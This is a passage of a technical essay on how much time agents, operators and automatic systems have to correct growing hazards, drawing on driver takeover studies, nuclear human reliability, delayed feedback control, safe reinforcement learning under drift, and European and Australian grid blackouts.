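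Analysts sometimes remove the slowest cases. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) used the collection by Zhang and colleagues to train a prediction program, but excluded the value of 19.79 s as an outlier because no other exceeded 8.7 s. That is reasonable for predicting a typical time, but a guarantee depends on the unusual cases, so an assessor should remove one only after finding out why it was slow and why that cannot happen again.

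A longer time budget would give drivers more time to take over. Experiments have often used 7 s, but Liang and colleagues found recommendations of between 5 and 15 s. In the experiments they compared, the recommended budget exceeded the takeover time by 6 s on average, more than twice the takeover time. They warn that drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it. They propose that the car predict how long its driver will need and add a buffer. The buffer would still have to be long enough for cases where the prediction is badly wrong.

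### Diagnosis in nuclear control rooms

Nuclear engineers have studied the same problem over minutes and hours. Fire Engineering's *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents* describes the timeline they use, in which the available time runs from the event that starts the accident to the moment when the operators' action would no longer help. Operators have to diagnose the problem and carry out the action within that time, and any time left over is the time margin.

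An analysis published by the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, shows how engineers find the end of that period. The analysts simulated accidents in a pressurised-water reactor, including a loss of coolant in which the operators have to start emergency water injection themselves. They looked for the latest time an operator could act and still meet the safety criteria, and concluded that operators had more time than they needed.

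Analysts express the probability that a crew will act in time with a time-reliability curve, which plots the chance that the crew has not yet made the correct diagnosis against the time since the first signal. As an invented example, suppose that half of all crews correctly diagnose a certain fault within 5 minutes, 19% have not done so after 10 minutes, and 4% have not after 20. If the crew has 30 minutes in all and needs 10 to carry out the remedy, 20 remain for diagnosis and the chance of not diagnosing the fault in time is 4%. If the remedy takes 20 minutes, only 10 remain and the chance rises to 19%. A slower remedy therefore makes a failed diagnosis more likely, even though it does not affect how the crew thinks.

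Serious accidents are too rare to provide the data for such a curve, so analysts combine simulator exercises with expert judgement. The far end of the curve, where failures are rare, is as uncertain as it is for drivers. In *Time Distribution Analysis for Task Primitives to Support Dynamic Human Reliability Analysis*, Yang, Boring and Park study how long small elements of an operator's task take and how much those times vary, so that simulations can estimate the time for a whole task from its elements. This makes better use of scarce data, but the elements are not independent, because a confusing alarm or a tired crew can slow all of them at once.

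A curve that depends only on time also ignores the effect of misleading information. At Buncefield, more time would not have helped as long as the supervisors trusted the stuck gauge. If a crew is wrong about the state of the plant, the curve may level off well above zero.

### When the hazard grows faster than the correction

In the examples so far, the agent acts once, by shutting a valve or braking to a stop. Some hazards need continual correction because any small deviation grows on its own. A stick balanced on a fingertip, for example, falls faster the further it leans, so the hand has to keep moving to stay under it.

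Suppose a deviation x grows at a rate g, and the agent pushes back in proportion to the deviation as it was a time d ago. The strength of the push is k:

> dx/dt = g × x(now) − k × x(d ago)

The push must outweigh the growth, so k has to be larger than g. But if k is too large, the agent goes on correcting a deviation that has already disappeared and pushes the system too far the other way. When x changes slowly, x(d ago) is roughly x − d × dx/dt, and the equation becomes

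> (1 − k × d) × dx/dt = −(k − g) × x

The deviation then shrinks only if k is larger than g and k × d is below 1. Both are possible only if

> g × d < 1

The approximation gives the right limit. Solving the original equation in full also shows how much freedom the agent has in choosing k.

| g × d | Values of k that work |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 to 15 times g |
| 0.5 | 1 to 2.5 times g |
| 0.9 | 1 to 1.17 times g |
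| 1 or more | None |

At 0.9, the agent has to know the growth rate to within a few per cent. Few agents know it that precisely, so a usable design has to stay well below the limit.

The algae that can double every five days have a growth rate g of 0.14 a day. With a delay d of 12 days, g × d is about 1.7. The managers can still kill the algae with one strong treatment if they start early enough, but they cannot hold the algae at a chosen level by treating in proportion to what they measured 12 days earlier.

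For a stick with its weight at the top, the growth rate g is √(9.8 / L) per second, where L is the stick's length in metres. *Intermittent Feedback-Control Strategy for Stabilizing Inverted Pendulum on Manually Controlled Cart* cites estimates of 0.08 to 0.22 s for the delay d in a person's nervous system when balancing a stick. With a delay of 0.2 s, g × d is 0.4 for a 2.5 m stick, 0.63 for a 1 m stick and 1.1 for a 30 cm stick.

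The stick does not follow the simple equation exactly because it has momentum, so a person also has to respond to how fast it is falling. The same kind of calculation shows that doing this raises the limit from 1 to about 1.4, which corresponds to a stick of 20 cm. People can also try to predict where the stick will be when their correction takes effect. *Controlling stick balancing on a linear track* (Nagy, Milton and Insperger, 2023) compared models with and without such prediction against the movements of 31 people. Prediction can offset some of the delay, but it depends on an accurate model of the stick.

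### Respect for unstable systems

The control engineer Gunter Stein (2003) used stick balancing to introduce a wider argument about the limits of control in *Respect the Unstable*, an article based on his 1989 lecture. By his calculation, balancing becomes much harder when the stick is shorter than about a foot and a half (46 cm). He attributed this to the ratio between the rate at which the stick's tilt grows and the fastest changes to which the controller can respond reliably. He argued that no design method can remove this limit, and that mathematical tools can hide it from the engineers who use them.

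Stein's main example was the X-29, an experimental aircraft with wings that swept forward. At some speeds, any change in its pitch grew at a rate of 6 per second, as fast as a one-foot stick tips over. No pilot could have controlled it unaided for long. Its computers and airframe allowed reliable corrections up to a frequency of 40 radians per second, which is less than seven times the growth rate. Stein recommends at least ten times. Several teams failed to find a design that met the usual standards, and the aircraft flew only because the authorities relaxed them.

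Delay is not the only limit. Every real controller has a strongest possible correction, u, and once the deviation exceeds u / g, it grows even under full correction. That is the point of no return. If the correction arrives after a delay d, the agent has to respond before the deviation reaches

> (u / g) × e^(−g × d)

This is 61% of the original limit when g × d is 0.5, and 14% when it is 2. Stein stressed that an unstable system under control is therefore stable only within a certain range. A large enough disturbance will carry it out of that range, however well the controller handles small ones.

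Stein considered the Chernobyl accident of 1986 a case of this kind. At low power, more steam strengthened the reactor's nuclear reaction, which produced more steam. Operating rules allowed sustained running only above 700 megawatts of heat, but the operators ran the reactor at about 200. Stein estimated from the final surge that power grew at a rate of 1.5 to 2 per second, about as fast as a ten-foot (3 m) stick falls. Most people can balance such a stick. The reactor's automatic controls responded, but the control rods moved too slowly and had too little effect.

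The operators had earlier switched off circuits that would have shut the reactor down automatically. Stein concluded that they would have had enough time to save the plant if they had left the circuits on, or had been unable to switch them off. He called his account a simplified interpretation, but the comparison with the stick shows why an assessor has to examine how strong and how fast the remedy is, as well as how long it takes to start.

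### Automatic and human response

Automatic systems can remove most of the time needed to diagnose a problem, decide on a response and authorise it, because engineers settle these steps in advance. In the fuel-storage guidance, an automatic trip took two minutes, compared with the ten allowed for people. The X-29 had to rely on automation.

But an automatic system can also act quickly on a false alarm. Suppose a car's computer mistakes a shadow for an obstacle and brakes at 8 m/s². A car 41 m behind it that reacts in half a second will stop in time. A driver who takes a second and a half could, in the worst case, hit the front car at about 70 km/h. A person driving the front car might have hesitated long enough to see that the road was clear.

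Engineers can reduce false alarms without waiting for further readings by installing several sensors. Suppose each of three sensors raises a false alarm on 1% of days and misses 1% of real emergencies, independently of the others. If any one of them can trigger the action, the system will raise a false alarm on about 3% of days but miss only one emergency in a million. If at least two have to agree, both rates are about 0.03%. The better choice depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

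As Stein explains, the X-29 carried three simpler backup controllers, built from different electronics, in case its three digital ones shared a fault such as a software error. False alarms can lead people to disable a protection system, leaving them without it when they need it.

A system can often divide the work between automatic controls and people according to how much harm a mistake would do. On the invented tank, an automatic valve could close at the alarm and leave the operator to find the cause afterwards. A false alarm would then interrupt a delivery, and the operator's 36 minutes would no longer count against the time budget. The choice is harder when the automatic action does harm, as when an electricity grid disconnects customers to prevent a wider blackout. Engineers have to decide beforehand how much evidence justifies the action, because nobody will have time to decide during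 the emergency.

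## Allowing for errors in the model

An engineer who sets an alarm or a braking distance has to predict where a quantity will be when the remedy takes effect, using a model that is always slightly wrong. For the tank, the engineer can allow for this by raising the rate bound, because an error in the inflow adds the same amount to the level every hour. In many other systems, each error makes the next one larger.

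### How a small error grows

Suppose a controller forecasts a quantity x using a model that gives the rate of change for each value of x. The model's rate may be wrong by up to e. A second error arises as soon as the forecast differs from the true value, because the controller then looks up the rate for the wrong x. If the true rate has a Lipschitz constant L, so that it changes by at most L for each unit of x, a gap of z between forecast and truth adds up to L × z to the error in the rate. The gap therefore grows at a rate of at most e + L × z. If it starts at zero, then after a time t it is at most

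> (e / L) × (exp(L × t) − 1)

The table uses e = 0.1 per second, first with L = 0.5 per second and then with a rate that does not depend on x, as in the tank.

| Length of forecast | Largest error, L = 0.5 | Largest error, L = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.13 | 0.1 |
| 2 s | 0.34 | 0.2 |
| 4 s | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| 6 s | 3.8 | 0.6 |

Increasing the time from 2 to 6 seconds triples the error in the last column but multiplies it by 11 in the middle one. To keep the error at 0.34 after 6 seconds, the engineer would need a model with an e of 0.009. The agent therefore needs a more accurate model for a longer time budget if it relies on a single forecast throughout.

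An agent that keeps measuring can manage with a worse model. If it measures x every 2 seconds to within 0.05, the measurement error can grow to 0.14 by the next reading and errors in the model can add up to 0.34, so the forecast is never off by more than 0.48. However, measuring does not shorten the time a correction takes to work. If that time is 4 seconds, the agent has to forecast x 4 seconds ahead at each reading, and that forecast can be off by about 1.6.

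The formula can also be far too pessimistic, because L measures how steeply the rate depends on x but not whether that dependence widens or shrinks the gap. Suppose x drifts back towards its normal value at 0.5 per second for each unit of deviation. L is still 0.5, but the drift now shrinks the gap, which never exceeds 0.2. The same lake can behave either way, depending on which side of its tipping point it is on.

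### Planning against the worst permitted drift

So far the model has had a fixed error. The rules of the environment can also change while the agent is acting, which would make a previously exact model wrong. Lecarpentier and Rachelson (2019), in *Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes a Worst-Case Approach using Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, designed a planner for this case. A Markov decision process is a standard description of a decision problem that lists the states, the actions, the probability that each action leads to each next state, and the reward for each move. They let the probabilities and rewards change over time, but only at a bounded rate.

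A reward may change by at most L_r per step. For the probabilities they use the Wasserstein distance, which is the amount of probability that moves multiplied by how far it moves. Shifting 10% of the probability to a state two squares away counts as 0.2. This distance may grow by at most L_p per step. The planner then works as follows:

1. The agent obtains a snapshot, meaning the exact probabilities and rewards at the present moment. It does not know how they will change.
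2. It builds a tree of possible futures, which branches first on its own actions and then on the states they could lead to.
3. For a move k steps ahead, it assumes that the reward has fallen by k times the permitted drift, and it shifts as much probability as k steps of drift allow to the worst possible next state.
4. It works back from the end of the tree and picks the action with the best result under these assumptions.
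5. It takes that action, obtains a new snapshot and starts again.

For example, suppose L_p is 0.1 and a move made now would certainly lead to a square that is one square from a pit. If the agent would make that move three steps from now, the planner assumes a 30% chance of landing in the pit. If the pit were three squares away instead of one, the planner would assume a 10% chance.

In step 3, the planner simplifies the problem by measuring the permitted drift from the snapshot. It may therefore assume a shift in one direction at one step and in the opposite direction at the next, which would require faster drift than the limit allows. This makes the plan more cautious than necessary, but the tree is much easier to search.

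Lecarpentier and Rachelson tested the planner on a small grid with a goal worth 1 at each end and holes worth −1. The goal on the right was closer, and later rewards counted for less. At first every move worked as intended, but moves to the left or right then became increasingly likely to slip sideways. In some runs this happened only on the left side of the grid, in others only on the right, and in others on both.

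A planner that treated the snapshot as permanent always set off to the right, because the risk did not appear in the snapshot. The worst-case planner always went left, to the more distant goal. It did badly if only the left became slippery and well if only the right did, but its results varied less than the first planner's. In the worst 5% of runs, it also earned more on average than a planner that knew the future, because the planner with that knowledge maximised its overall average and accepted some bad outcomes. Lecarpentier and Rachelson note that these runs do not cover every drift the limit permits.

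The main drawback is the amount of computation required. In the worst case, each further step the planner looks ahead multiplies the work by the number of states times the number of actions. With 20 states and 4 actions, the tree can have 80 branches after one step, about 260 billion after six and about 10^19 after ten. The test looked six steps ahead, and its 96 runs of at most ten moves involved up to 90 million simulated transitions. The planner therefore can't handle a slow hazard, which requires looking far ahead, unless each step covers a longer time, and a longer step also allows more drift.

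### Training against a slow opponent

Later work avoids the tree by training one program against another. In *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024), one program controls a simulated body while an opponent changes physical properties, such as the body's mass, to make the first program perform badly. Most earlier methods let the opponent choose new values at every step, so a pendulum could be heavy at one moment and light at the next. Programs trained this way become too cautious because they learn to handle jumps that rarely happen. *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* limits how far the opponent can move the values in one step.

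The experiments used five simulated bodies, each with three variable properties on a scale from 0 to 1. The opponent could change the properties by at most 0.001 per step, so it needed at least 1,000 steps to move one across its full range. The scores below are averages over the five bodies and ten random seeds. Ordinary training scores 0 by definition, and a leading method with an unrestricted opponent scores 1.

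| Training | Worst case, slowly changing properties | Worst case, fixed properties |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 0 |
| Properties varied at random | 1.47 | 0.52 |
| Unrestricted opponent | 1 | 1 |
| Slow opponent | 2.90 | 1.02 |
| Slow opponent, program can see the properties | 3.07 | 0.39 |

Training against a slow opponent helped a great deal when the properties changed slowly, even if the program could not see them. It gave no clear advantage when the properties were fixed at an unfavourable value. For the simulated ant, it lost all the benefit of the standard method, scoring −0.06 instead of 1. A limit on how fast the properties change doesn't limit the values they can eventually reach, so a program that handles slow drift well may still fail at some of those values.

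The "worst case" in the first column is the worst that a trained opponent found. Zouitine and colleagues checked that the opponent had stopped improving, but a stronger one might still have found a worse case. They also tested the programs with changes of up to 0.1 per step, 100 times the limit used in training, and the programs still did better than their rivals. However, those changes were random, like the coin toss described earlier, and random changes are a much weaker test than deliberately harmful ones.

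For programs that cannot see the properties, Zouitine and colleagues proved a limit on how fast the guaranteed total reward can change. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, the limit per step is

> γ / (1 − γ)² × L_P + 1 / (1 − γ) × L_r

Here L_P is the largest total change in the transition probabilities per step, and γ is the factor that discounts later rewards. If γ is 0.99, L_P is 0.001 and the rewards don't change, the limit is 9.9 per step. The total reward cannot exceed 100, so after about ten steps the proof no longer rules out losing all of it. Almost all the evidence for the method therefore comes from the experiments.

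### Exploring while the safe area changes

Lecarpentier and Rachelson's planner starts from an exact snapshot, which a robot on unfamiliar ground does not have. Wachi, Kajino and Munawar (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes with Time-Variant Safety*, studied a robot that has to learn which places are safe while their safety keeps changing. Each place has a safety value that must stay above a threshold, and the robot can measure it only where it stands.

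It estimates the other values with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that assumes nearby places and times are alike and gives a range of plausible values for each. Wachi and colleagues add two Lipschitz constants, L_s for distance and L_t for time. The robot counts a place as safe if some place it already considers safe satisfies

> lowest plausible value there − L_s × distance − L_t × time elapsed ≥ threshold

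Suppose the lowest plausible value at one spot is 1.0 above the threshold, and the two constants are 0.1 per square and 0.1 per step. One step later, every place within nine squares of it counts as safe. After five steps that radius has shrunk to five squares, and after ten only the spot itself remains. Without new measurements, the robot soon has nowhere it can count as safe.

In an unchanging environment, a robot can stay safe by making sure it can return to where it came from. In a changing one, that place may have become dangerous. Wachi and colleagues therefore require that, from every place it visits, the robot can move to one that will still be safe at the next step. This is weaker than recoverability as defined earlier, because the next place may lead to a dead end. To make that less likely, the robot prefers places with high safety values.

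In 100 randomly generated grids of 20 by 20 squares, the robot never entered an unsafe place or classified one as safe, but it recognised only 43% of the safe places. A version that ignored the passage of time was both less safe and less efficient. It entered unsafe places in 36 of the grids and recognised only 28% of the safe places.

A second test used a square kilometre near the Moon's south pole, where a solar-powered rover has to stay in sunlight. The rover took no unsafe actions, compared with 17 for the version that ignored time. Wachi and colleagues had only five images for a mission of about 15 days, so they interpolated the brightness linearly between images. The light in the test therefore changed smoothly, but the edge of a real shadow can cross a 10 m square much faster. They exclude hazards that appear suddenly between two steps, and all-or-nothing ones such as cliffs and rocks.

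Their proof also does not cover the settings in these tests, because it requires a much wider range of plausible values. For ten readings and a 10% chance of failure, the range would extend at least 170 standard deviations either side of the estimate, if we set the term for the information gained from the readings to 1. Hardly any place would count as safe with a range that wide. The tests used 1.4 standard deviations, and a normally distributed value falls below such a range about 8% of the time. The 100 runs without a failure are experimental evidence, and they are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 3%.

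### Exploring with continuity alone

Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues, in *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, dispensed with the statistical model. They assume that each action in each state always has the same outcome, and that similar actions in similar states have similar outcomes. If the robot has seen where one jump lands, a nearby jump must land within

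> L_s × difference in starting position + L_a × difference in action

of the same spot. Each further observation gives another such region, and the true landing place has to lie in all of them. The robot takes an action only if every possible landing place is one from which it knows it can return to its starting area.

In one simulation, a robot jumps along a line. The ground is firm within 3 units of the centre, then gets muddier until, at 9 units, the robot cannot move. On firm ground, it can jump up to 12 units. The correct constants are L_s = 3 and L_a = 1. Before exploring, the robot has information only about how jumps work on the firm ground.

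The robot knows, for instance, that a jump of 3 towards the centre from position 3 lands at 0. The same jump from position 4 must land within 3 units of 0, which is firm ground, so position 4 is safe. The robot can then treat 4 as an acceptable landing place and repeat the argument for positions slightly further out. The process stops at 4.5, and the robot has to make a new jump to learn more.

In the simulation, a robot that jumped at random got stuck after a few moves, while the method kept the robot out of the deep mud. The method also expanded the safe area faster than choosing safe actions at random. Bıyık and colleagues tested it only on two one-dimensional problems. They warn that the boundary of the safe area grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and the robot has to explore all of it.

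### When the smoothness constant is too small

Bıyık and colleagues assume that someone has estimated the constants beforehand. They point out that too large a value is still safe but slows exploration. The muddy ground also shows the danger of too small a value. The table gives the furthest position, calculated from the rule above, that the robot would count as safe before its first exploratory jump.

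| Assumed L_s | Furthest position counted as safe |
|---|---|
| 6 | 3.6 |
| 3 (correct) | 4.5 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 1.25 | 15 |
| 1 | No limit |

An engineer who measured the constant on the firm ground would get exactly 1, because there a robot that starts one unit further out also lands one unit further out. The robot would then count the whole line as safe, including the deep mud, however many measurements the engineer took and even if they were all perfect.

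Doubling the measured value as a precaution gives a constant of 2. The robot would then correctly count positions up to 6 as safe, but it would make a mistake further out. From 8.8, the longest jump back takes the robot to 8.4. With a constant of 2, the robot would conclude that the same jump from 9 lands no further out than 8.8, and would count 9 as safe, although it could never leave that position. With the correct constant of 3, it would allow for the jump landing at 9 and stay away from that position.

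A long record without accidents is therefore weak evidence that a constant is large enough. The random grids that Wachi and colleagues used are another example. The settings they report imply that the safety value typically changed by about 0.5 per unit of distance, but the robot assumed a limit of 0.1. It still never failed, presumably because the Gaussian process alone was enough to keep it safe. In a place with fewer measurements or a steeper drop, the wrong constant might have caused a failure.

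A derived constant can also be too small. Lecarpentier and Rachelson take L_p + L_r as the limit on how fast the expected reward for an action can change. Suppose a hole worth −1 lies one square from a goal worth 1. Moving 10% of the probability from the goal to the hole counts as a drift of 0.1 but lowers the expected reward by 0.2. Their limit holds only if the rewards of two states never differ by more than the distance between the states, an assumption they do not list. This condition fails at the edge of a hole, where the agent most needs the limit.

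As with a rate bound, the best source for a smoothness constant is a physical limit. Without one, engineers often use the steepest slope between any two measurements, which can easily be too low, like a rate bound taken from records. Noise can also make it too high. Two readings taken 0.1 apart, each with an error of up to 0.05, can give a slope that is wrong by 1. The robot could also learn the constants as it explores, but Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that it would then lose the absolute guarantee.

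Sometimes no single constant holds everywhere. In the second simulation, the robot jumps on a hill that becomes steeper without limit. The simulation used a constant of 1.4, which by calculation is valid only within about 7.5 units of the centre. This was enough because the robot had to turn back before 6.6 units. Like the reactor period below prompt criticality, such a constant holds only within a certain range.

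### Comparing change with the ability to recover

The methods described so far need a limit on how fast the environment changes. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, which Timothy Tomashevskiy published in July 2026, instead compares a forecast of the change with changes the learning program has handled before.

The program condenses its recent experience into a list of numbers that describes current conditions, and forecasts how this list will change over the next ten updates. The distance between the present and forecast lists is the expected change. Its recovery capacity is the size of change from which it has recovered in the past, meaning that its rate of safety violations stayed below a tolerated level afterwards. Dividing the expected change by the capacity gives a ratio. When the ratio exceeds 1, the program lowers the risk it will accept:

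> accepted risk = normal limit − λ × (ratio − 1)

Suppose the forecast change is 0.8 and the capacity is 0.5, so the ratio is 1.6. With λ at 0.2, the limit on accepted risk falls from its normal 0.30 to 0.18. The program would normally allow an action with a predicted risk of 0.25, but now replaces it with the least risky one available. Training can also use the same ratio as an extra penalty for risky actions.

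Tomashevskiy tested this in a simulation of a car merging onto a motorway. At each step, there was a 50% chance that the density, speed and aggressiveness of the traffic would suddenly change. Each version trained for 20,000 steps with each of ten random seeds. The table gives the share of steps with a safety violation, such as a collision or too small a gap.

| Version | First 1,000 steps after a switch | Steps 3,000 to 5,000 after a switch | Worst 1,000 steps |
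|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 6.9% | 7.0% | 8.4% |
| Penalty in training | 5.6% | 6.0% | 4.2% |
| Restricted actions | 5.1% | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| Both | 4.4% | 4.0% | 5.4% |

Using both measures reduced violations in the first 1,000 steps by about a third, from 6.9 ± 0.7% to 4.4 ± 1.0%, and the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. Restricting actions alone did better in the other two columns, so the evidence for adding the penalty is weak.

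The figures themselves are also open to doubt. With a switch every two steps on average, the first 1,000 steps after one switch contain about 500 others, so the first column cannot measure recovery from a single change. Tomashevskiy acknowledges that the windows can contain further switches. The middle two rows are also inconsistent. The worst 1,000 steps of a run cannot have fewer violations than the average 1,000 steps after a switch, yet the table gives 4.2% for the worst and 5.6% for the average in one row, and 3.4% and 5.1% in the other. At least one of these columns must contain an error or use a different definition from the published one.

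The results of the July experiment also left out how well the car drove, and a car that hardly moves can have few violations. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints*, had reported both violations and driving performance, measured as reward, in May for a broader method that included the same kind of ratio. An unrestricted program averaged 165 violations and a reward of 178. Fixed safety limits reduced these to 4.8 and 119, and the adaptive method to 1.6 and 110. Most of the reduction in violations therefore came from having any limits at all. The adaptive method removed two thirds of the remaining violations and lowered the reward by another 8%. It read the traffic conditions directly from the simulator, an advantage a real car would not have.

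A capacity estimated from past changes may not hold for the next one, just as a rate bound taken from the tank's records may not. Two changes of the same size can differ in difficulty, for example if one makes the traffic denser and the other blinds a sensor. As *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* notes, other research has found that a program's ability to learn can decline over time, so an old estimate of its capacity may be too high.

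Another problem is that the July method calculates the capacity using only the changes from which the program recovered. Suppose the program has met ten changes of size 0.3 and recovered from all of them, and ten of size 0.8 and recovered from three. The 90th percentile of the 13 changes it recovered from is 0.8, so the method would set the capacity at 0.8, even though the program failed to recover from seven of the ten changes of that size. A safer calculation would include the failures and set the capacity below the smallest change that has caused one. In this example, any forecast change of 0.8 would then trigger the restrictions.

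## A complete assessment of one system: frequency in an electricity grid

In an electricity grid, inertia has its literal meaning. The heavy generators in conventional power stations turn in step, and their speed sets the frequency of the supply, which in Europe is 50 cycles a second, or 50 Hz. When a power station fails, customers keep drawing the same amount of power. The missing power comes from the rotation of the remaining generators, so they slow down and the frequency falls.

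If the frequency falls too far, other generators disconnect to protect themselves and the whole system can collapse. Engineers can restart a grid after a collapse but cannot reverse one that is under way, so an assessor can treat a blackout as the permanent damage to avoid. *Project Inertia Phase II*, a study by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, looks for total blackouts where the frequency leaves the range 47.5 to 51.5 Hz. Before the frequency falls to the lower limit, automatic relays disconnect some customers to keep the rest supplied, starting at 48.8 Hz in Britain.

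### From stored energy to a rate bound

*Inertia* (2018), by the Texas grid operator ERCOT, expresses the energy stored in a spinning machine in megawatt-seconds. Dividing this energy by the machine's rated power gives its inertia constant, in seconds. Generators with a total rating of 50 GW and an inertia constant of 4 seconds therefore store 200 GW-seconds.

The stored energy is proportional to the square of the speed, so a machine that loses 1% of its speed gives up about 2% of its energy. It follows that

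> initial rate of fall = nominal frequency × lost power / (2 × stored energy)

If a 50 Hz grid with 200 GW-seconds of stored energy loses 1 GW of generation, its frequency starts to fall at 0.125 Hz a second. If nothing responds, it reaches 48.8 Hz in 9.6 seconds, or in 4.8 seconds with half the stored energy. The 200 GW-seconds could in principle supply 1 GW for 200 seconds, but the frequency reaches 48.8 Hz after the grid has used less than 5% of that energy.

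This rate bound comes from conservation of energy, but it holds only for an assumed loss and amount of stored energy. ERCOT shows that the stored energy varies by hour and season with the number of conventional generators running. Solar panels and most modern wind turbines connect through electronics and normally add nothing to it. The operator therefore has to recalculate the bound throughout the day.

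### The first ten seconds

Grid operators pay for reserve, which is power that generators and batteries add automatically when the frequency falls. Suppose an operator holds 1 GW of reserve, exactly enough to replace the lost power station. The reserve starts to arrive after 2 seconds and rises steadily to its full amount at 10 seconds. The table shows the frequency for two levels of stored energy.

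| Time after the loss | What happens | 200 GW-seconds | 100 GW-seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The power station fails | 50.00 Hz | 50.00 Hz |
| 0.5 s | Control systems have measured the fall | 49.94 Hz | 49.88 Hz |
| 2 s | Reserve starts to arrive | 49.75 Hz | 49.50 Hz |
| 5.6 s | Relays disconnect customers in the weaker grid | 49.40 Hz | 48.80 Hz |
| 10 s | Reserve reaches its full amount | 49.25 Hz | – |

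With 200 GW-seconds, the fall stops at 49.25 Hz and nobody loses power. With 100 GW-seconds, the relays disconnect customers after 5.6 seconds, only 0.8 seconds later than with no reserve, because most of the reserve arrives too late to help. These figures slightly overstate the fall because many motors draw less power as the frequency drops.

Nobody in a control room could diagnose the fault and act in this time, so the operator decides beforehand how large a loss to prepare for and how much reserve to hold.

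### Great Britain, 9 August 2019

At 4:52 on a Friday afternoon, lightning struck a transmission line. According to National Grid ESO, which ran Britain's grid at the time, the Hornsea offshore wind farm immediately cut its output by 737 MW, and a steam turbine at the Little Barford power station shut down, removing another 244 MW. Some small generators also disconnected, as the operator would expect after a lightning strike, bringing the total loss to 1,131 MW.

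The frequency then fell fast enough to trigger a different kind of protection in other small generators. This protection disconnects a generator when the frequency changes quickly, because such a change can mean that the local network has separated from the grid. The disconnections removed another 350 MW, which made the frequency fall faster across the whole grid. In a grid with 200 GW-seconds of inertia, the 1,131 MW loss would make the frequency fall at 0.14 Hz a second, and the extra 350 MW would raise the rate to 0.19.

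The UK government's *GB Power System* (2019) puts the total loss from the initial event at about 2,100 MW, against 1,000 MW of reserve. The frequency fell to 48.8 Hz, and Networks' *What can we learn from August 9th?* reports that relays disconnected 1.1 million customers within 80 seconds of the lightning strike. MacIver's *An analysis of the August 9th 2019 GB transmission system* (2021) notes that Britain had not used this scheme for eleven years. The scheme kept the rest of the country supplied.

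The average fall over those 80 seconds was only 0.015 Hz a second. Without any reserve, a grid with 200 GW-seconds would have fallen from 50 to 48.8 Hz in 8.5 seconds after losing 1,131 MW. The reserve, which included 475 MW of batteries, therefore delayed the fall considerably, but it was too small. Even if all 1,000 MW had arrived instantly, more than half of the eventual loss would have remained uncovered. More inertia would have slowed the fall, which might have kept some of the small generators connected.

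The operator had sized its reserve to cover the failure of the largest single source. That rule is sensible if power stations fail independently, but one lightning strike affected two of them and many small generators. To estimate the largest loss, an assessor therefore has to consider everything a single cause could disconnect, including equipment that disconnects in response to the disturbance.

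### South Australia, 28 September 2016

In South Australia's 2016 blackout, the frequency fell too fast for the relays. According to *Black System South Australia 28 September 2016* (2017), the final report by Australia's market operator, AEMO, two tornadoes damaged three transmission lines and caused six voltage dips within two minutes. Nine wind farms then reduced their output by 456 MW in less than seven seconds. Eight of them had a protective setting that allowed only a certain number of dips within two minutes.

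More power flowed in from the neighbouring state of Victoria to make up the difference. About 0.7 seconds after the last wind farm cut its output, the flow on the main link became so large that a protection scheme disconnected it. This left South Australia disconnected from Victoria, with a shortfall of about 1,000 MW against a demand of 1,826 MW. The state's grid frequency collapsed and some 850,000 customers lost power.

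The state had lost the link before without a blackout. *AEMO releases final report into SA* (2017) quotes AEMO's explanation that fewer conventional generators were running this time, so there was much less inertia than in three earlier separations. The frequency fell so fast that it dropped below 47 Hz before the relays could stop it.

This kind of protection can fail abruptly if the frequency falls too fast. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the relays act at 49 Hz, the system collapses at 47 Hz, and measuring the frequency and opening the switches takes 0.4 seconds. If the frequency falls at 1 Hz a second, it reaches 48.6 Hz before any customers are disconnected. At 3 Hz a second, it reaches 47.8 Hz. At 6 Hz a second, it reaches 46.6 Hz, so the switches open after the collapse. The limit is 5 Hz a second, however many customers the relays could disconnect.

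The earlier separations were poor evidence about the next one because the amount of inertia had changed. In February 2016, AEMO and ElectraNet, which owns the state's transmission network, had also warned in *Renewable Energy Integration in South Australia* that the grid was becoming more susceptible to rapid changes in frequency after a separation.

Low inertia was only part of the cause. According to AEMO's modelling, the state would have stayed connected to Victoria if the wind farms had not reduced their output. The wind farms' owners removed that risk by changing the protective setting. AEMO also concluded that forming a stable separate grid would require more inertia under some conditions, better load shedding (the automatic disconnection of customers) and, at times, smaller flows on the link.

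### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

The official investigation found that voltage was the main problem in the Iberian blackout. Early arguments had often concerned inertia, because much of Spain's power that day came from solar panels. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a set of slides, calls the blackout the most severe in Europe for over 20 years and the first of its kind. The table combines the slides' timings with those in Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, an account of the 472-page final report.

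| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise at many points in Spain |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, with 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 MW starts to disconnect in several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
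| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France, the last connection, disconnects |

Voltage depends on *reactive power*, which flows back and forth between the grid and the equipment connected to it without doing any net work. Lightly loaded lines produce it and push the voltage up. Generators and large coils called shunt reactors can absorb it and bring the voltage down.

Spain's wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. When about 500 MW of large plants reduced their output, they absorbed less, and the voltage rose. Some generators then disconnected to prevent damage from the high voltage and stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage further and disconnected more generators. The second large disconnection came 19 seconds after the first, and the third came one second later.

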